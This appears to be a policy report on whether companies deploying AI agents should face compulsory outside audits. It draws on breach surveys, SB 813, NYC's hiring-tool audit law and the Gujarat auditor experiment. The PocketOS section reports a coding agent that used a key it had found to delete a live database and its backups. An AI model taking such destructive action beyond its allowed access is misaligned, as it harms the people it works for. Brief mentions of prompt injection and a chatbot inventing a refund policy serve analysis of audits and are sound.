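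Customers can reduce the cost by sharing an audit of the vendor's agent. If the audit costs $300,000 and 200 customers rely on it, each customer's share is $1,500. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that audits of frontier models would save every buyer from investigating the same model alone. Each customer would still have to pay for a check of its own permissions and staff. That could be too expensive for a ten-person software company, so any mandate would need to either exempt small, low-risk deployers or give them a very simple audit.

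The last objection is that a state licence could make people trust an audit more than they should. A policyholder who learns that a "state-designated expert" has examined her insurer may assume that the state has approved its AI agent. SB 813 requires the agency to publish a disclaimer that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, but she is unlikely to read the agency's website. The law also doesn't divide the designation by sector, so an IVO that knows cyberattacks very well could legitimately assess an insurer without ever having handled a claim.

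Supporters can reply that unlicensed certificates already create false comfort and that nobody can withdraw the right to issue them. Licensing at least lets the state respond to bad work, but the state has to find that work first, and California's plans rely heavily on what auditors report about themselves. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report that summarises its methods and describes any changes to its governance and funding. The law doesn't require the report to include how many companies failed an assessment or how many had a serious incident after passing one.

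## Whether enterprises already protect their AI deployments adequately

Surveys published in 2026 suggest that most companies don't control their AI agents well, although the evidence is weaker than the precise percentages make it seem. If most companies did, compulsory audits would mainly cost them money, because an outside audit is worth paying for only if it finds something the enterprise would otherwise have missed.

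### How widely companies use AI and agents

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. In the period ending 3 May 2026, 19.8% said yes (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). The share was 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail. By late October the national figure had reached 24.2% (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*). Willison calculated an average of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees over six surveys up to October (*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026).

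Older figures from this survey look much lower, partly because until November 2025 the bureau asked a narrower question about AI used "in producing goods or services". Among the largest firms, about 12% said yes to that question in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the new one by February 2026. Willison warns against comparing the two figures.

The share of businesses that didn't know whether they used AI rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the late October survey, just after the bureau replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the question to comply with an executive order. The new name may well have confused people, though almost one business in ten had been unsure under the old wording too. Some forms may have reached the wrong person, but a company that really doesn't know whether it uses AI can't give an auditor a list of its AI systems.

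Other surveys give very different figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. Two official British surveys also differ. One found that 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, while the UK government's *UK business data survey 2026* reports 41%, but only among businesses that handle digitised data. These make up 86% of all businesses, so the second figure would be about 35% of all businesses if the rest use no AI. The remaining gap probably comes from differences in timing and wording.

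The best recent figures on the use of AI agents come from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), for which the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and the survey counts respondents rather than companies, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of change than to the exact level.

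In the same survey, nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. This matters for audits because a tool built in-house comes without a vendor's SOC 2 report, and the company that built it takes on the vendor's security duties as well as its own.

### What breached companies say about their controls

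IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report has some of the most detailed figures on how companies secure AI. For the 2026 edition, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM (2026) paid for the research and analysed the results. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that IBM also sells security products, including the kinds that the findings favour.

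IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that about 21% of the organisations in its sample had a security incident involving an AI model or application, up from 13% in the previous report. Of the organisations that reported such an incident, 92% lacked proper access controls on their AI. Proper controls here mean granting access by role and requiring more than one proof of identity. Across the whole sample, 40% used access controls on their AI models and data.

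By a rough calculation, about 4% of such organisations with access controls would have had an AI-related incident, compared with about 32% of those without. Out of 1,000 organisations, 400 would have used access controls and 210 would have had an incident, but only about 17 would have had both an incident and proper access controls. This assumes that both survey answers refer to the same controls.

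The eightfold difference doesn't prove that the controls prevented the incidents. A company that restricts access to its AI probably does other things well too, and a manager who has just dealt with a breach is more likely to call the old controls improper. On the other hand, some organisations without controls may have had no AI to attack. If so, the incident rate among those that had AI was higher than 32%.

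ComplexDiscovery compares what breached organisations reported in the last two editions:

| Practice | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| A finished AI governance policy | 37% | 32% |
| Strict approval before deploying AI | 45% | 38% |
| Technology for AI governance | 39% | 33% |
| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Adversarial testing | 22% | 25% |

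Most of these figures fell while more large companies were scaling up agents. But Ponemon draws a new sample each year, so the table doesn't show that any particular company became more careless. The audit figures may also overstate how many organisations check for unapproved AI, because IBM (2025) gave the 34% as a share of organisations that had an AI policy. If the 29% has the same base, only about 9% of all breached organisations regularly looked for unapproved AI in 2026. The share with an incident involving unapproved AI tools rose from 20% to 43%.

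The 32% with a finished policy describes the 602 organisations in the sample and shouldn't be read as an estimate for all companies. All 602 had suffered a breach, and if good controls prevent breaches, they will have worse controls than average. But Ponemon's recruitment method favoured organisations with mature security programmes, which would have the opposite effect. ComplexDiscovery explains that the sample isn't statistical, so it has no margin of error, and that nobody can work out the size or direction of any bias.

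### What the UK government's survey found

The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) is better on this point because its sample is meant to represent all UK businesses, whether or not they have had a breach. The government paid for the survey and has no security products to sell. The research company Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025.

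About 31% of businesses used AI, were adopting it or were actively considering it. Only 24% of this group had any security practices or processes to manage the risks from AI. Another 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

Companies that are only considering buying AI can't fairly be criticised for not securing it, but the figures also allow an estimate for businesses that had already adopted AI tools. About 7.4% of all businesses had AI security practices (24% of 31%), and 21% had adopted AI tools. Even if every business with such practices was an adopter, only about 35% of adopters would have had them. So at least six in ten UK businesses with AI tools had probably done nothing specific to secure them.

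Some of those businesses may not need to do much. A florist who uses a chatbot to write birthday cards doesn't need a red team. The survey had no question about what the tools could do, so its results don't distinguish the florist from a company whose agent makes payments.

Large businesses do far better on general security than small ones:

| Practice | All businesses | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|
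| Some requirement for two-factor authentication | 47% | 90% |
| A list of critical assets | 29% | 70% |
| A formal incident response plan | 25% | 76% |
| A review of risks from immediate suppliers | 15% | 48% |
| A requirement that suppliers hold some certificate | 11% | 41% |

The survey included only 155 large businesses, so their figures could easily be off by about eight percentage points. Even so, they give some support to people who trust industry to check itself. Large companies also appear to be asking more of their suppliers, since the share that requires a certificate was only 21% a year earlier. Similarly, Tinkoff and colleagues found in the McKinsey survey that the 6% of respondents whose organisations gained most from AI were much more likely than others to report work on preventing unauthorised or unintended actions.

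About half of large businesses still don't review the risks from their immediate suppliers, and AI agents often come from suppliers. Even a company that spots a problem may buy the product anyway. Someone at a medium-sized business told the government's interviewers that its new customer database didn't support multifactor authentication. They had raised this during the rollout, but the company adopted the software regardless.

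Small companies are the weakest group. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 owners who had completed its US training programme for small businesses, and about 74% of those who used AI had no formal policy on how their staff could use it (The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026)). These owners are probably more organised than most, so the share may be higher among small companies in general. But three people who work in one room can manage without a written policy, so the missing policies are weaker evidence of poor safety than the lack of access controls.

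Defenders of current practice could instead point to the low cost of most breaches. In the British survey, the median business that had suffered a breach or attack put the cost of its most disruptive one at £0. Even at the 95th percentile, the cost was £4,000, or £10,000 for medium and large businesses. IBM's average is far higher, at $4.99 million per breach, but its study covers organisations that suffered an actual data breach. The British survey counts any attack the business noticed, and about half of the affected businesses had experienced nothing except phishing.

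The British figures are a useful correction to alarming averages, but they cover only the cost to the business. If a company's chatbot leaked a customer's medical details and the company spent £200 on the response, the survey would include the £200 but not the customer's loss.

### Four failures that became public

A few well-documented cases show which controls were missing and whether an audit would probably have caught the problem.

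#### Salesloft's Drift

Salesloft, a sales software company, supplied a chat product called Drift for other companies' websites. Many of those companies connected Drift to their customer records in Salesforce. In August 2025, attackers who had stolen Drift's access tokens used them to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. The victims included Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, security firms that presumably had more expertise with access tokens than most companies.

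Salesloft had failed to protect the tokens, but its customers could have limited the damage. Okta, which sells identity software, said the attackers also tried to get into its Salesforce account and failed because the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses. An auditor who listed the applications connected to a customer's Salesforce account would probably have asked why a chat tool could read so many records from anywhere on the internet. The auditor would have been much less likely to notice the theft of the tokens, which happened at the vendor.

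#### McDonald's hiring chatbot

McDonald's restaurants used a chatbot called Olivia, from the vendor Paradox.ai, to screen job applicants. In mid-2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into the vendor's system through an old test account with an easily guessed password. They found that the system didn't check whether a user was allowed to see an applicant's record. They estimated that the flaw exposed up to 64 million records. They looked at only a few, and Paradox.ai said nobody else had used the account.

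The vendor had not closed an unused account, required a strong login or checked permissions for each record. Competent testers routinely find such failures, so an audit of Paradox.ai would probably have uncovered them if its scope had included old test accounts. An audit of McDonald's alone would probably have missed them, unless the auditor had the right to test the vendor's system.

#### PocketOS

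PocketOS's coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with a key it had found, although nobody had broken into the company's systems. The key had delete rights, and PocketOS kept no separate copy of the backups. An auditor would have had a good chance of finding both weaknesses by searching the test environment for keys and asking where the backups were. But no law required PocketOS to have its agent audited, and a company like it might not have bought an audit voluntarily.

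PocketOS also shows how a survey can overstate protection. In the British survey, 88% of businesses said they had backups. The question didn't cover whether one command could destroy the backups along with the original data, so PocketOS could truthfully have said it had backups the day before the deletion.

#### Air Canada

In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, although the airline's policy didn't allow it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. The chatbot was probably simpler than the ones companies deploy now, but newer ones can make the same mistake. The airline didn't regularly check the chatbot's answers against its own rules, and an audit focused only on security would have had no reason to do so. An auditor who asked the chatbot a range of questions about refunds might have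 caught the error.

### What the evidence can't show

Neither PocketOS nor Air Canada suffered a data breach in the usual sense, so surveys of breaches would probably miss both. They would probably also miss an insurer whose agent wrongly refuses thousands of valid claims.

Companies also don't disclose many of the failures they do notice. Only 40% of the British businesses that had identified a breach or attack said they had reported their most disruptive one outside the organisation. A confidential survey can pick up some unreported breaches, but not undetected ones. Public cases like Drift are therefore a poor guide to how often AI deployments fail. They over-represent failures that affected famous companies, that researchers wanted to publicise, or that victims chose to describe online.

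Nearly all the figures on controls are self-reported, so they have the same weakness as a vendor's answers to a questionnaire. The HIPAA audits in US health care showed how much self-assessments can miss. Similar audits for AI, with outsiders testing the agents of a random sample of companies, would be far more informative than another questionnaire.

The British interviews ended in December 2025, and IBM's study covered breaches only up to February 2026. The cyber agencies' joint guidance on agents came out in May, so neither survey could measure any improvement it caused. IBM commissioned a follow-up that month, and 456 of the 602 organisations replied. About 356 of these knew about the latest frontier models' hacking abilities, and 85% of that group planned to spend more on security. This is encouraging, but planned spending doesn't show that their AI deployments are already better protected.

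The most serious gap is that none of these sources gives a failure rate per deployment. To calculate one, somebody would need to count the AI systems in use and the failures among them over the same period, including failures that never became public. IBM's 21% is the share of breached organisations that had an AI-related incident, so the home insurer can't use it to estimate how likely its claims agent is to fail next year.

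Without that rate, it is hard to say whether an audit is worth its price. Suppose an audit costs £50,000 a year and would halve the annual chance of a £2 million loss. It pays for itself only if that chance is above 5% without the audit. Critics of compulsory audits would be right about this company if the chance were 1% but wrong if it were 15%, and the surveys don't provide enough information to distinguish the two cases. They do show that many companies lack basic controls, which makes it hard to believe that enterprises in general already do enough.

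### Old lapses or new kinds of failure

IBM thinks most AI-related incidents have familiar causes. The most common were compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (the interfaces that connect programs) and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each. Organisations that used open-source models had incidents at a similar rate to those that used a vendor's AI, which suggests that how a company runs its AI matters more than whose model it chooses. Drift and the McDonald's chatbot fit this reading, since neither case required anyone to fool a language model.

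People who oppose new audit duties could argue that if the problems are old, companies can fix them with security methods they already know, without a new profession of AI auditors. But companies don't necessarily fix familiar problems on their own. Experts have recommended two-factor authentication for many years, and more than half of British businesses still don't require it.

The opposing view is that AI, particularly agents, creates failures that ordinary security doesn't address. In IBM's study, prompt injection incidents cost an average of $5.89 million, compared with $4.37 million for compromised applications, plug-ins and APIs. Model inversion, in which an attacker works out private training data from a model's answers, cost $6.07 million. But ComplexDiscovery notes that some other attacks on models cost less than cloud misconfigurations.

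These averages also rest on few cases. About 126 of the 602 organisations had an AI-related incident. If each named one cause, the two most common causes would account for about 68 of them, leaving about 58 for all the others. With so few cases, one very expensive breach could substantially change the average for prompt injection. IBM's data is therefore stronger evidence that prompt injection causes losses than that it costs more than older attacks.

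The case for something new doesn't depend on those averages. In an ordinary break-in, the attacker must first steal an access key, but an AI agent already has one and may misuse it because of a malicious message, a badly worded instruction or its own mistake. Only 46% of the organisations in IBM's study said they secured the accounts and keys that machines and agents use in AI work.

Both readings seem right about part of the problem. Narrow permissions are an old idea that an ordinary security auditor can check, and they would have limited the damage at PocketOS and at many of Drift's customers. But the same auditor might never check whether a chatbot's advice is true. A company that has fixed every familiar lapse would be much safer than most of the companies surveyed, yet its agent could still refuse valid claims.

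## Whether outside audits work, and whether it matters who pays

An audit reduces harm only if the auditor finds a real weakness, the company fixes it, and the fix prevents a loss. In the HIPAA audits of US health care, outside auditors found lapses that self-assessments had missed. There is less evidence on whether companies fix what auditors find and whether the fixes prevent losses, and hardly any of it concerns AI. The most useful evidence comes from a British security certificate, a New York City law on hiring software and an experiment with factories in India.

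### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations against common internet attacks. The scheme covers firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection and software updates. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified* describes the basic level as a verified self-assessment, in which the organisation answers questions about its own controls and a certifier reviews the answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent tests of the same controls.

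In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, a UK government minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim on their insurance than those without a certificate. A 2026 UK government press release gave the same figure for the previous year's claims and added "proving it works". An earlier figure from the NCSC was 80%. According to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), the NCSC compared certified organisations with others that had the same insurance policy but no certificate. This is fairer than comparing all firms, because differences in what the policies cover can't explain a gap in claims.

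But a firm that applies for a certificate probably differs from one that doesn't. It may already have a competent IT manager who installs updates promptly, and it would then make fewer claims even if the certificate changed nothing. Certified firms are rare. The Record reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose every certified firm is careful, and so are a fifth of the uncertified firms with the same insurance. Without a certificate, a careful firm has a 1% chance of making a claim in a year. The result then depends on how often careless firms claim:

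| Careless firms' yearly chance of a claim | Gap in claims if the certificate does nothing | Reduction the certificate must cause to produce a 92% gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44% | 86% |
| 4% | 71% | 73% |
| 10% | 88% | 34% |
| 15% | 92% | 2% |

For selection to explain nearly the whole gap, careless firms would have to be about 15 times as likely to claim as careful ones. That is a big difference, so the scheme probably prevents some claims. But if careless firms were ten times as likely to claim, the certificate would prevent only about a third of careful firms' claims, much less than the 92% in the headline.

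Insurance claims are also an imperfect measure of harm. CyberSmart notes that many certifiers include insurance with the certificate, often for free, and a small firm that forgets about this cover won't claim after an attack.

The evaluation the government published with the speech doesn't remove these doubts. Among other evidence, it includes a survey of certified organisations, in which 82% were confident that the scheme protects them. Organisations that have paid for a certificate and done the work may well be right about its benefits, but they can't know how many attacks they would have suffered without it.

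Even a large effect would be stronger evidence for the five groups of controls than for outside audits, because most certificates are at the basic level. According to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation*, 27,027 organisations gained a certificate in the year to May 2023, and certifiers issued 8,407 Plus certificates, which require an independent test. Fewer than a third of certified organisations therefore had one. Comparing claims between basic and Plus holders would be better evidence of what the outside tester adds, though firms that choose Plus may also be more careful.

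The government could avoid the selection problem by running a trial that offers free certification to 2,000 firms chosen at random from 4,000 volunteers. If 2% of uncertified firms make a claim in a year and certification really prevents 92% of claims, the effect would be obvious within a year, with about 40 claims in the uncertified group and about three in the certified group.

The British figures don't apply to ISO/IEC 27001. Selection could also distort a comparison of companies with and without that certificate, possibly in both directions. Companies often seek it because large customers demand it, and having such customers may attract more attackers. A certified company may also detect breaches that a less organised one would miss, which would make it look worse than it is. A fair study would follow the same companies before and after certification, compare them with similar companies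 that got their certificates later, and count breaches that outsiders discovered as well as those the companies reported.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* is closer to the audits that legislators now propose for AI. It applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion, so it regulates deployers, even though most rent the tools from vendors. The city began enforcing it in July 2023.

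DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the law's three main duties. An employer that uses an AI hiring tool must hire an independent auditor each year to test it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

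The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group, which is the rate at which the tool selects people from that group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can comply with it while using a tool with a ratio of 0.5, although other laws may forbid this.

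For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers in October and November 2023, looking for audit reports and notices to candidates. They behaved like job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After further checks, the researchers counted 18 reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The students found no posted audit for about 95% of the employers in the study, but this doesn't show that those employers broke the law. Such an employer might not use a tool of this kind, might have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't find, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law.

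The law's definition makes this worse, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two banks buy the same tool, and one gives its score 50% of the weight in a decision while the other gives the score 30% and an interview 40%. Only the first bank needs an audit, and an applicant can't find out which bank that is. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law didn't apply to them.

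The published audits also look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer removed a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas before the students began their search, although it may have stopped using the tool.

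An employer has a reason to hide a bad audit result, since a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination lawsuit. Its lawyers may decide that a possible fine from the city is the smaller risk. *Null Compliance* therefore concludes that researchers can't know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or just made it harder to monitor.

### The city's enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper.

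The department had also reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. The department hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

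The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It plans to route complaints properly, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations should help because an inspector can see how much weight a recruiter gives the tool's score.

### What carries over from bias to security

A bias audit calculates a hiring tool's impact ratio from past decisions about applicants, who don't usually change tactics after each rejection to get past the tool. A security auditor has to anticipate attackers who do change tactics when an attempt fails. The results from New York therefore can't show how well a security auditor would find a prompt injection.

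The problems with scope and disclosure also apply to audits of companies that deploy AI agents. If a law required audits only for agents that "substantially" control payments, the home insurer could argue that its claims handlers make the important decisions. A criterion that outsiders can check, such as whether the agent holds a key that can move money, would work better. A public register of companies with such agents would also show which ones had not filed an audit.

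Security audits are harder to publish than bias audits. A bias report can embarrass an employer, but a detailed security report on the claims agent might also show an attacker how to steal from the insurer. The insurer could send the full report to a regulator and publish only the scope, the date, the overall result and whether it had fixed the serious problems. But the regulator would then need staff who could understand the report, since almost nobody else would see it.

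New York employers also have trouble getting information from their vendors. *Null Compliance* notes that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to a tool's inner workings or training data. Security auditors of companies that deploy AI have the same limited access.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that audits can reduce harm, and that their reliability depends on how auditors get their work, comes from a study of factories. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They measured how honestly auditors reported pollution and how much the factories emitted.

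Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to get a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed certification every two years and could lose it for a false report, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

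An audit cost factories about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time), but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

The two-year experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them in a group with four changes:

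- **Assignment:** The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- **Central payment:** The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund in the first year.
- **Re-checks:** Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the factory.
- **Pay for accuracy:** In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

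The other factories continued to hire their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges re-check some of these factories too, without telling the auditors in advance. They could then compare the auditors' reports in each group with a second team's measurements at the same factories.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, while the re-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low that they looked odd.

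| Result near the end of the second year | Factories that chose their own auditor | Factories with the four changes |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limits in audits, compared with re-checks, for all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The changes therefore removed about 80% of the false passes. Readings just below the particle limit were still much more common in the audits than in the re-checks, so some auditors were still dishonest.

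Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms' reports were more reliable under the new system. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted better auditors.

Factories in the group with the four changes also cut their pollution. A separate survey measured emissions in both groups about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the changes, a modest fall compared with how much readings varied between factories. The dirtiest factories reduced their pollution the most.

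Those factories had good reason to fear an honest report, because Gujarat's regulator gave its harshest penalties to the worst polluters and could disconnect their water and electricity. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected about 10% of the factories in the study that filed audits. For a company like PocketOS, which has no specialist regulator, an honest audit might change much less unless its customers or insurer acted on it.

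The experiment also didn't increase the number of factories that filed reports. In both years, about 30% of factories in the reformed group filed no report, although some may have been exempt. Gujarat and New York both had this gap, because better auditors can't report on a company that doesn't let them in.

### Why the experiment can't isolate payment

The Gujarat results are consistent with the claim that auditors lie because their clients pay them, but they don't prove it, because the factories in the reformed group got all the changes as one package. The client couldn't dismiss the auditor, the fee was nearly twice the usual price, and there was a one-in-five chance that someone would repeat each of the auditor's readings. Any of these changes could have made auditors more honest.

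Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year, but it doesn't come from random assignment. To separate the effects of all four changes experimentally, they would have needed a group for every combination, which means 16 groups of about 30 factories each. That is probably too few factories per group to detect anything but very large effects.

They also argue that each change depends on the others. If a central fund paid auditors well but nobody re-checked their work, a factory could still bribe them. If the factory chose the auditor, auditors known for leniency would still get work, even with some re-checks. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

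Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. The re-checks would be harder to copy for AI, because two honest teams attacking the same agent may try different prompts and get different results, whereas two teams measuring the same chimney can use the same equipment. Re-checking an agent's permissions or payment limit would be more like re-checking a pollution reading, because the auditor's report should match the settings on the day of the audit.

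### Accountants after Enron

When similar doubts arose about company accounts in the US, the government changed who supervised auditors but left companies to pay them. Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. It had also paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, large fees for consulting. In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to decide who may audit public companies, investigate bad audits and fine those responsible.

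New rules in 2003 also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but the Act didn't require this. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform, in any country or industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

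The PCAOB is therefore a precedent for supervising auditors whose clients pay them, though it does not show that payment by the client is harmless. Brundage and colleagues use it as the model for the "auditor of auditors" they propose for AI. However, PCAOB inspectors had settled accounting rules to apply, while an inspector of AI auditors would often have to judge whether the test itself was any good.

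### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies that bear on whether this distorts ratings. In one, Griffin and Tang studied a single agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. They found that the agency's internal surveillance team judged the debt more accurately than the team that issued the ratings, which had closer ties to the business side. The gap between the two teams' judgments also predicted later downgrades.

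Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. This pattern comes closer than the Gujarat study to isolating the effect of money. But the comparison wasn't randomized, and the agencies may have differed in other ways, such as their methods.

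A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the rating agencies required payment up front, and California's SB 813 has a rule against fees that depend on an audit's outcome. Both weaken the link between the fee and a favourable result, but a borrower can still take its next deal to a more lenient rating agency. AIUC is tied even more closely to the result, because it also accredits the auditors and sells insurance for the agents it certifies.

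### The allegations about Delve

Delve, a start-up, sold software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and other evidence of compliance. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver (2026), alleged in the post *Delve* that the company faked compliance while making its customers believe it was real. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the post accused Delve of generating identical audit reports, fabricating evidence of security controls and sending certification work to unaccredited firms overseas.

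Delve denies this. It called the post "misleading" and said it contained inaccurate claims, The American Bazaar reports. Delve said the reports were similar because they used standard industry templates. Templates could explain repeated wording in descriptions of common controls, but not identical test results if the companies' systems were different. The allegations remain unproven, and the writer says they worked for a former client of Delve, which would give them inside knowledge but perhaps also a grievance.

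Delve has lost business partners since then. The start-up investor Y Combinator removed it from its public list of companies, and Delve's chief operating officer confirmed that the two had "parted ways", according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. Inc. reports that several customers announced they were moving to other platforms. These departures don't prove the allegations, since a partner may leave simply to protect its own reputation.

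The case still matters for deployers because an auditor may depend on a software maker for new clients. The AICPA's ethics guidance covers this kind of arrangement. Rules about the fee for a single audit wouldn't address this dependence.

Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises companies that rely on SOC 2 reports to ask who did the audit and whether they had a conflict of interest. It also suggests that reports of zero incidents at dozens of organisations are suspicious. But a purchasing manager at the home insurer usually sees only one supplier's report. Someone with access to hundreds of reports, such as a regulator or the AICPA, could much more easily find the same paragraph or test result in many of them.

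### Comparing the remedies

In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues warn that when the audited company pays the auditor (an "auditee pays" arrangement), competition for contracts can lead auditors to approve companies without real scrutiny. They list other possible sources of payment: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, large business customers, or an industry-wide levy. They don't recommend any of these yet because the evidence is limited. Their proposals are for AI developers, but auditors of companies that deploy AI face the same basic conflict of interest.

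| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The company can't pick a lenient auditor | The auditor may lack the right expertise |
| Pooled fees | The auditor's income doesn't come directly from the client | The auditor can take the money and do little work |
| Rotation | A new auditor may spot what the last one missed | Lenient auditors still attract new clients |
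| Re-inspection | A false report can come to light | The second inspector must be skilled and honest |
| Liability | A bad audit can cost the auditor money | Small or hidden losses rarely lead to a claim |

#### Re-inspection

Re-inspection is probably the best place to start, because a regulator can introduce it without changing who hires or pays the auditor. Suppose an auditor could save £20,000 by faking the tests of the home insurer's agent. If the regulator repeats 20% of audits and recognises every fake, a penalty above £100,000 makes faking unprofitable on average. If an auditor fakes ten audits, the regulator has about an 89% chance of repeating at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

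These figures depend heavily on the regulator's skill. New York's department found one problem where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. If a regulator repeated 20% of audits but recognised only one fake in 17, it would catch about 1.2% of fakes. The penalty would then have to exceed £1.7 million.

For AI agents, the second inspector also needs to arrive soon after the first or test a saved copy of the same version. If the vendor updates the model between the two visits, the update could explain a different result even if the first auditor was honest. If an audit and a re-check each cost £50,000, repeating 20% of audits would add an average of £10,000 to each one, which is manageable.

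#### Random assignment and pooled fees

Random assignment prevents a company from shopping for an easy auditor. California's advisers have suggested that the state consider a similar system for frontier developers, in which officials choose the auditor. For deployers, the auditor should be drawn at random only from those who know the sector, since someone who has spent years testing hospital software may not recognise a badly handled insurance claim.

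An assigned auditor could also threaten a bad report unless the company paid extra, because the company can't switch auditors. Duflo and colleagues point out that a fixed fee helps to prevent this, and also stops the company from bargaining the price so low that the auditor skips the tests. But AI deployments vary more than textile plants do, so a single fee would be too high for a simple chatbot and too low for an agent with access to 30 systems. A regulator could set a few price bands based on the number of systems and the agent's powers.

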